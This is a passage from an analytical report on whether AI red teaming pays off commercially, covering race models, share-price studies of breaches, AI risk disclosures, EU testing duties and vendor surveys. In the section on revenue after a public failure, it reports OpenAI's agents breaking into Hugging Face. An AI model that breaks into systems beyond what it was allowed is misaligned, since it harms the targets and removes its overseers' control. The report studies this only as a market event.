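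The loss is larger if the first company to launch keeps most of the customers. Anderson argued in 2001 that in such markets it can be rational to ship an insecure product and fix it later. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) includes a game with a simple version of this choice. In each round, a company moves forward 1.0 step if it develops AI safely and 1.5 steps if it develops AI unsafely. A race lasts nine rounds on average, in which time a company that always develops safely moves 9 steps and one that always develops unsafely moves 13.5. Each unsafe choice adds to the chance that the company loses everything at the end, so unsafe development is worthwhile only if that chance stays small enough.

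In that game, only the careless company bears the added risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead models a race to build human-level AI in which one developer's failure could ruin everybody. A developer that waits is set back by the delay and is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. Fear of coming second leads developers to undervalue waiting, even when more testing would make everyone safer.

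A legal minimum for testing could reduce this pressure by making every rival slow down. In Tsoy's model, such a minimum never lowers investment in safety, although a strict one cuts profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a model with different costs and no competition among the firms that build on the AI. In that model, a weak rule can make the product less safe. The results differ, and both depend on assumptions that nobody has checked against real firms, which is a reason not to rely on either model for policy.

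### What nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have published reliable estimates of the following quantities for AI red teaming:

| Quantity | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Chance of a serious loss before testing, and its size | The most that testing could save |
| Reduction in that chance per dollar, for people and for software | Whether the best budget is zero or hundreds of thousands of dollars |
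| Share of the flaws missed by software that people find, and the reverse | Whether to pay for both |
| Share of repairs that still work after later updates | How long the benefit of a campaign lasts |
| Extra price or sales that credible testing brings | Whether there is any competitive gain |
| Time before rivals match the testing | How long that gain lasts |
| Profit lost for each week of delay | Whether to test before launch or alongside development |

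Attack success rates can't fill the second row, which requires the change in the chance that a real attacker causes a real loss. They measure how often an attack works under test conditions. If criminals need only one attack that works, making an AI model resist twice as many attacks does not halve the chance that it costs its owner $10 million.

A company can estimate some of these figures privately. Its sales staff may know roughly what a week's delay costs, and its engineers can rerun old attacks to see which fixes still work. The chance of a rare, expensive failure is much harder to estimate, because even a company with years of records may never have had one.

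## Evidence of commercial returns

A company could earn back what it spends on red teaming by losing less to failures, by selling to customers and in countries that require testing, or by taking business from rivals. The "competitive dividends" that VentureBeat promises depend on taking business from rivals. Researchers know most about reducing losses from failures, although they have mainly measured what failures cost, not how many failures testing prevents.

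### What a breach costs shareholders

Economists often estimate the cost of a security breach from the company's share price, using a method called an event study. They work out how the shares normally move with the market, then compare that with what the shares did when the news broke. If the shares would normally have risen 1.2% but fell 0.3%, the "abnormal return" is −1.5%.

In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues examined 167 incidents at 73 listed North American firms between 2012 and 2022. Over the three days around the news of an incident, the firm's shares returned on average 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points less than expected, depending on the method.

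An ordinary statistical test suggests that chance would seldom produce a gap this large. But that test treats every incident as independent evidence, and most of the firms were technology companies, whose shares tend to move together. To correct for this, Maréchal and colleagues divide the test statistic by

√(1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of firms and r is the average correlation between the parts of their returns that the market doesn't explain. With 48 firms and a correlation of only 0.012, the divisor is about 1.25, which makes the evidence a fifth weaker. Share prices also swing more than usual when a breach makes the news. After the researchers allowed for that too, the statistic in one version of their analysis fell from 2.6 to 1.2, when the usual standard is about 2. The best estimate is still a loss of about 0.8%, but the data can't rule out zero.

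Thefts of data may be worse. Maréchal and colleagues found an average loss of 1.2% to 1.3% from data breaches, the only one of the 11 kinds of incident they tested with a statistically significant effect. With that many tests, one weakly significant result could easily be luck. However, *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) had found a similar loss, 1.1% of market value, when attackers took customers' personal data, which makes the later result more believable.

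The event study's abstract reports an average loss of 5.2% for health companies, but the study's table shows that this estimate is not statistically significant. That makes it a poor basis for a hospital supplier's testing budget.

*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) used a larger sample of 776 incidents at US-listed firms and found an average loss of $309 million on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. The losses were larger when major news outlets covered the attack, when the attack was severe, and when the firm had not been attacked before.

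Dollar averages like these can mislead a smaller company. A 1% fall in share price costs shareholders $10 billion at a trillion-dollar firm and $3 million at a $300 million firm, so a few very large firms can determine the average.

Estimates of direct costs are far lower. IBM, which sells security products, put the average cost of a breach at $4.88 million in its 2024 yearly survey. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali note that all 604 organisations surveyed, across 16 countries, had suffered a breach. Romanosky's 2016 study of more than 12,000 incidents, summarised by Maréchal and colleagues, found an average cost of $6 million but a median of $170,000.

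| What the estimate counts | Source | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in share value after a data breach | Maréchal and colleagues | $1.9 billion | $105 million |
| Fall in share value over three days, all attacks | Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | $619 million | not given |
| Cost of a breach, by survey | IBM | $4.88 million | not given |
| Cost of a cyber incident | Romanosky | $6 million | $170,000 |

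The gap arises partly because listed firms are bigger, and part of it may be lost future business. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* that when attackers took personal financial information, shareholders lost much more than the attack's out-of-pocket costs. The extra loss was greater where the attack hurt sales growth more.

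These results make the $10 million loss assumed for the imaginary e-mail assistant look reasonable. If the company is worth $1 billion, a fall of 1.1% to 1.3% costs its shareholders $11 million to $13 million. Testing that cuts the chance of a breach from 40% to 9% would then save them about $3.4 million to $4 million on average, at a cost of $694,000. But the 40% and the 9% are still guesses, and share-price studies can't be used to estimate them.

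### Does earlier care reduce the damage?

The evidence conflicts. According to Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, research by Kamiya and colleagues shows that share prices fell less after an attack if the board had already been managing risk actively. But Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali themselves found larger falls at firms with stronger systems for protecting private data. They suggest that investors lose more trust when security fails at a company with a good reputation for it.

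Neither result shows whether security spending is worthwhile for a company, because both studies cover only attacks that succeeded. Suppose a careful firm has a 5% chance of a breach each year and would lose 2% of its value if one occurred, while a careless firm has a 20% chance and would lose 1%. The careful firm's expected annual loss is half as large (0.1% of its value against 0.2%), but an event study would make the careful firm look twice as bad because the attacks it prevented don't appear in the data.

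One study links extra spending to a financial gain, though for local governments. Jensen and Paine (2023), as described by Maréchal and colleagues, followed US municipalities that had suffered ransomware attacks. Over the next two years, the municipalities spent more on information technology and the interest rates on their bonds fell. Jensen and Paine think the spending reduced the risk of another attack, so investors accepted lower rates. They may be right, but improving finances could also have allowed a city to spend more on technology and borrow at lower rates.

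### When the failure comes from AI

The evidence above concerns ordinary security, and research on AI failures gives companies less evidence. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. They found that the failures reduced firm value, and did so more at small firms and in more recent years. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

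If that order is right, companies and researchers may be focusing on different failures than investors do. Most of the red-teaming papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed dealt only with disputed harms such as hate speech. A company that tests only to protect its share price might do better to look for wrong answers. But protecting the share price would be a poor reason to ignore discrimination, since much of the harm falls on people who don't own the shares.

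*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average loss of 21.04% after AI incidents, but from only five US firms. The average would be almost the same if one of those firms had fallen by 90% and the other four by 4% each. The firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than others. AI incidents may have weakened them, or firms already in trouble may have been more careless with AI.

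*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think many AI failures cost the company responsible very little. US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected AI incidents from three public databases, sorted them into 24 kinds of risk, and checked whether the companies involved in each had disclosed that kind of risk before the incident or in their next regular filing.

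For 950 of 1,901 incidents, the company didn't disclose that kind of risk either before or after the incident. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, didn't mention this kind of risk in the filings immediately before or after. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, compared with 2% of incidents that damaged public information, democracy or the distribution of power.

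One explanation is that harms to the public rarely cost the company money. If so, testing for them may greatly benefit society without benefiting shareholders. But Allmendinger and colleagues had data on companies' disclosures, not their costs, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company a little or a lot. Their sample also excludes private companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI is linked to more incidents in the databases than any listed company except Alphabet.

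Allmendinger and colleagues cite figures from the Conference Board, a business research group, showing that 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in their filings in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The law firm Jones Walker reports that 38% mention damage to their reputation. However, Oxford Economics' *Mapping the unknown* describes the language in these filings as generic, with little information about how often incidents happen or how severe they are. The filings indicate what companies fear, or what their lawyers advise them to mention, but not what they have lost.

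### Testing as a condition of sale

The second possible return is access to customers. This is easiest to establish where the law requires testing, because a company that doesn't test can't legally sell there.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, so the duty falls mainly on the largest developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them for violations, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which would justify a large testing budget even if the testing found nothing.

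The article doesn't require people to carry out the attacks. A developer might satisfy it mostly with software, so the law is a clearer reason to spend on red teaming in general than on human testers.

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An auditor can check a company's paperwork without anyone attacking its models, so neither the law nor the accord guarantees more red teaming.

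A duty that applies to every large developer gives none of them an advantage over the others, but it may favour large companies over small ones that have to meet it. A required test that costs $1 million adds 10 cents per customer for a company with 10 million customers and $10 for one with 100,000. The larger company would gain even if its testing were no better. The EU's duty partly avoids this problem by exempting most smaller models.

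A universal requirement can also make information less useful to buyers. Allmendinger and colleagues describe research on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2011 guidance on cybersecurity disclosures. Before the guidance, companies that warned investors about cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. Afterwards, companies disclosed such risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the connection weakened. If every AI developer has to publish an audit, customers will learn little from an audit's existence and will need to see what the auditor found.

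Customers can require testing before they buy. Suppose a bank will buy the e-mail assistant only if outsiders have tested it. If the test costs $100,000 and the contract would bring in $300,000 a year after other costs, the test pays for itself in four months. The advantage over rivals may be brief, because a rival could buy a similar test and compete for the same contract.

A company can measure commercial returns more easily than most other returns from red teaming, because it doesn't have to guess the probability of a catastrophe. Its sales staff can record which contracts required evidence of testing and which customers left because there wasn't any. It can also ask its insurer to quote for the same policy with and without an outside test.

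### What investors reward

Data breaches seem to drive some customers away, and some of that business presumably goes to competitors. Maréchal and colleagues report that Lending, Minnick and Schorno found lower deposits at banks and lower sales at other companies after a breach. The companies' shares also did 3.5% worse than expected over a year.

But a breach may also make investors suspicious of the attacked firm's competitors. Other research cited by Maréchal and colleagues found that trading volume and uncertainty rose at these rivals. In the study of AI incidents at five financial firms, the whole industry's shares fell by 0.13% over three days. That fall is tiny, but shares would have risen if investors had expected the rest of the industry to profit. A careful company can lose from a careless rival's failure if customers can't tell the two apart.

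*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that investors care about AI risk. It examines share prices in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, using existing ESG ratings (scores for environmental, social and governance practices) as a rough measure of how carefully firms managed risk. Firms in the lowest fifth of the ratings did 2.9% worse than expected, and firms in the highest fifth did 1.0% better.

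The gap was larger among firms more exposed to AI, and most of this pattern came from the social part of the ratings, especially privacy and data security. That makes it less likely that investors simply preferred well-run companies. However, an ESG rating doesn't measure red teaming, and the study excluded technology firms, so it covers companies that use AI rather than those that build it.

Their model also gives a reason to doubt that going "all-in" is worthwhile. It sets the chance of a damaging event at

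p = p₀ + ηz(1 − s)²

where p₀ is the basic risk, z is how much the firm uses AI, s is the quality of its risk management from 0 to 1, and η measures how dangerous AI is in careless hands. A firm that improves s from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the squared term by 0.28. A firm that improves it from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces it by only 0.08, so the same improvement removes 3.5 times as much risk at the careless firm.

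Ceccarelli and Wang chose this formula, but their results fit it. After they allowed for other differences between firms, those with the worst ratings did 2.3 percentage points worse than those in the middle, and the differences between the middle and the top were small and not statistically significant. Investors seem to have penalised poor risk management without paying much extra for excellence.

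Options prices in the study suggested that investors had become more worried about sudden, large losses at the careless firms, which may explain why prices moved. Expectations that careful firms would win more customers do not seem to explain it, because stock analysts did not raise their earnings forecasts for those firms relative to careless ones over one year, five years or the longer term.

Investors who worry less about a firm will accept a lower return on its shares, which makes the shares more valuable. A firm that is expected to earn $100 million a year forever is worth $1 billion if investors want a 10% return, and about $1.01 billion if they want 9.9%, a 1% increase with no new customers. The firm benefits because it can raise money more cheaply, but a security leader wouldn't normally call this a competitive advantage.

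Later, however, shareholders in careful firms made less money than shareholders in poorly rated ones. From January 2023 to December 2024, a portfolio that bought poorly rated firms with high AI exposure and bet against the well-rated ones gained about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as investors' reward for taking the risk of an AI disaster, but it could also mean that investors had overestimated the danger in 2022.

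Openness about security may also have financial benefits. In a 2010 study, Gordon, Loeb and Sohail compared 1,641 firms that voluntarily disclosed information about their security with 19,266 that did not. Maréchal and colleagues report that the firms that disclosed tended to be worth more, and that the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell their shares was narrower. But firms with good security had more reason to disclose, so disclosure itself may not explain these differences.

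### What the red-teaming surveys measured

VentureBeat argues that companies undervalue red teaming, citing a Gartner survey in which 73% of organisations recognise the importance of dedicated red teams but only 28% maintain them. The figures match those in Gartner's *Improve Cyber Resilience by Conducting Red Team Exercises* (Dhivya Poole and Carlos De Sola Caraballo, 9 September 2024), which Picus Security quotes on a page promoting the report.

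The quoted wording is different. Gartner found that 73% of respondents thought the red team role contributed significantly or highly significantly to their security goals, and that 28% had at least one full-time red teamer. An organisation could value red teaming highly without having a full-time red teamer, for example if it hires an outside firm twice a year or its security staff do some of the work. The 45-point gap is therefore a poor measure of how many organisations fail to act on their beliefs. The survey also wasn't specifically about AI.

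Different survey wording produces a very different number. In a 2023 survey of 664 security and IT staff by the Ponemon Institute and Bishop Fox, a security company that sells red teaming, 424 (64%) used red teaming. Bishop Fox adds that the most mature security organisations often use it. Organisations with good security probably also have larger budgets, so this doesn't show that red teaming made them secure.

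By July 2026, Gartner's analysts were writing about AI directly. *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone* (Schmidt and Xu, 2026) predicts that AI vendors that adopt robust automated red teaming "will earn trust and stay compliant". This is a forecast, and it concerns software more than human testers. The title also says GPT-Red sets the tone for a new "baseline", which suggests that automated red teaming is a cost of staying in the market more than an advantage.

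An experiment could show whether customers pay for testing, which surveys of what security staff do can't. A software marketplace could show business buyers the same AI assistant at various prices, and show some of them, chosen at random, the results of an outside test. If buyers who saw the results were willing to pay $12 a month and the others $10, the extra $2 would be a fair estimate of what credible testing is worth to them. The company selling the assistant could then compare that with the cost of the test. A follow-up in which every rival product also had a test report would show how much of the $2 remained.

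### Revenue after a public failure

If customers punished developers for poor safety, OpenAI would have been a likely target in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. In late September, Axios put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources.

If both figures are right, revenue rose by about 75% in seven weeks. OpenAI has not confirmed the higher figure, and the two reports may define revenue differently. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, which could have added far more revenue than the incident took away. For example, if revenue would otherwise have reached $75 billion, the incident cost OpenAI $5 billion a year in sales, but these figures would not show that loss.

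The comparison also covers only one kind of failure. The agents didn't steal the personal data of OpenAI's customers, which is the kind of breach most clearly connected with losses in the share-price studies. Customers may forgive a developer more readily for harming somebody else than for exposing their own e-mail. Still, the most widely reported AI safety failure of the year had no visible effect on sales, which is evidence against the claim that the market reliably punishes weak safety.

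Competition can also weaken safety commitments. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, though it continued to test its models. A company that expected customers to reward the stricter pledge would have had less reason to drop it, and Anthropic apparently thought that falling behind would hurt it more than dropping the pledge.

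A company may still respond to public criticism of its product. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an independent audit that compared the error rates of commercial AI systems for different groups of people. After the results became public, the providers narrowed the gaps. We can't tell from the audit whether they had lost customers or only feared losing them. Still, publishing comparable results may give developers a stronger commercial reason to improve than publishing the number of hours their red teams worked.

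### The market for testing

The firms that sell the tests may be the clearest commercial winners so far. In September 2025, the networking company F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, whose products include automated red teaming. F5 evidently expects many companies to want such tools, but the price does not show whether those customers will recover their money.

The people who find the flaws can earn much less. Anthropic, for example, paid its early crowdworkers roughly $15 an hour. Low wages make it easier for a company to profit from human testing, since even one serious flaw that software missed can justify many hours of work. Specialists cost more, but at $150 an hour, the $694,000 budget in the e-mail example would still buy about 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time work by one person, if none of it went to tools or repairs.

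Growth in this market shows demand, but companies have several reasons to buy tests that don't improve security much. A manager may want to satisfy a regulator, win a contract or avoid blame after an incident. Each of these can be worth paying for, and the cheapest acceptable test is often enough. A company that buys red teaming to improve security has to pay more, for skilled testers with a broad scope and enough engineering time to fix what they find.
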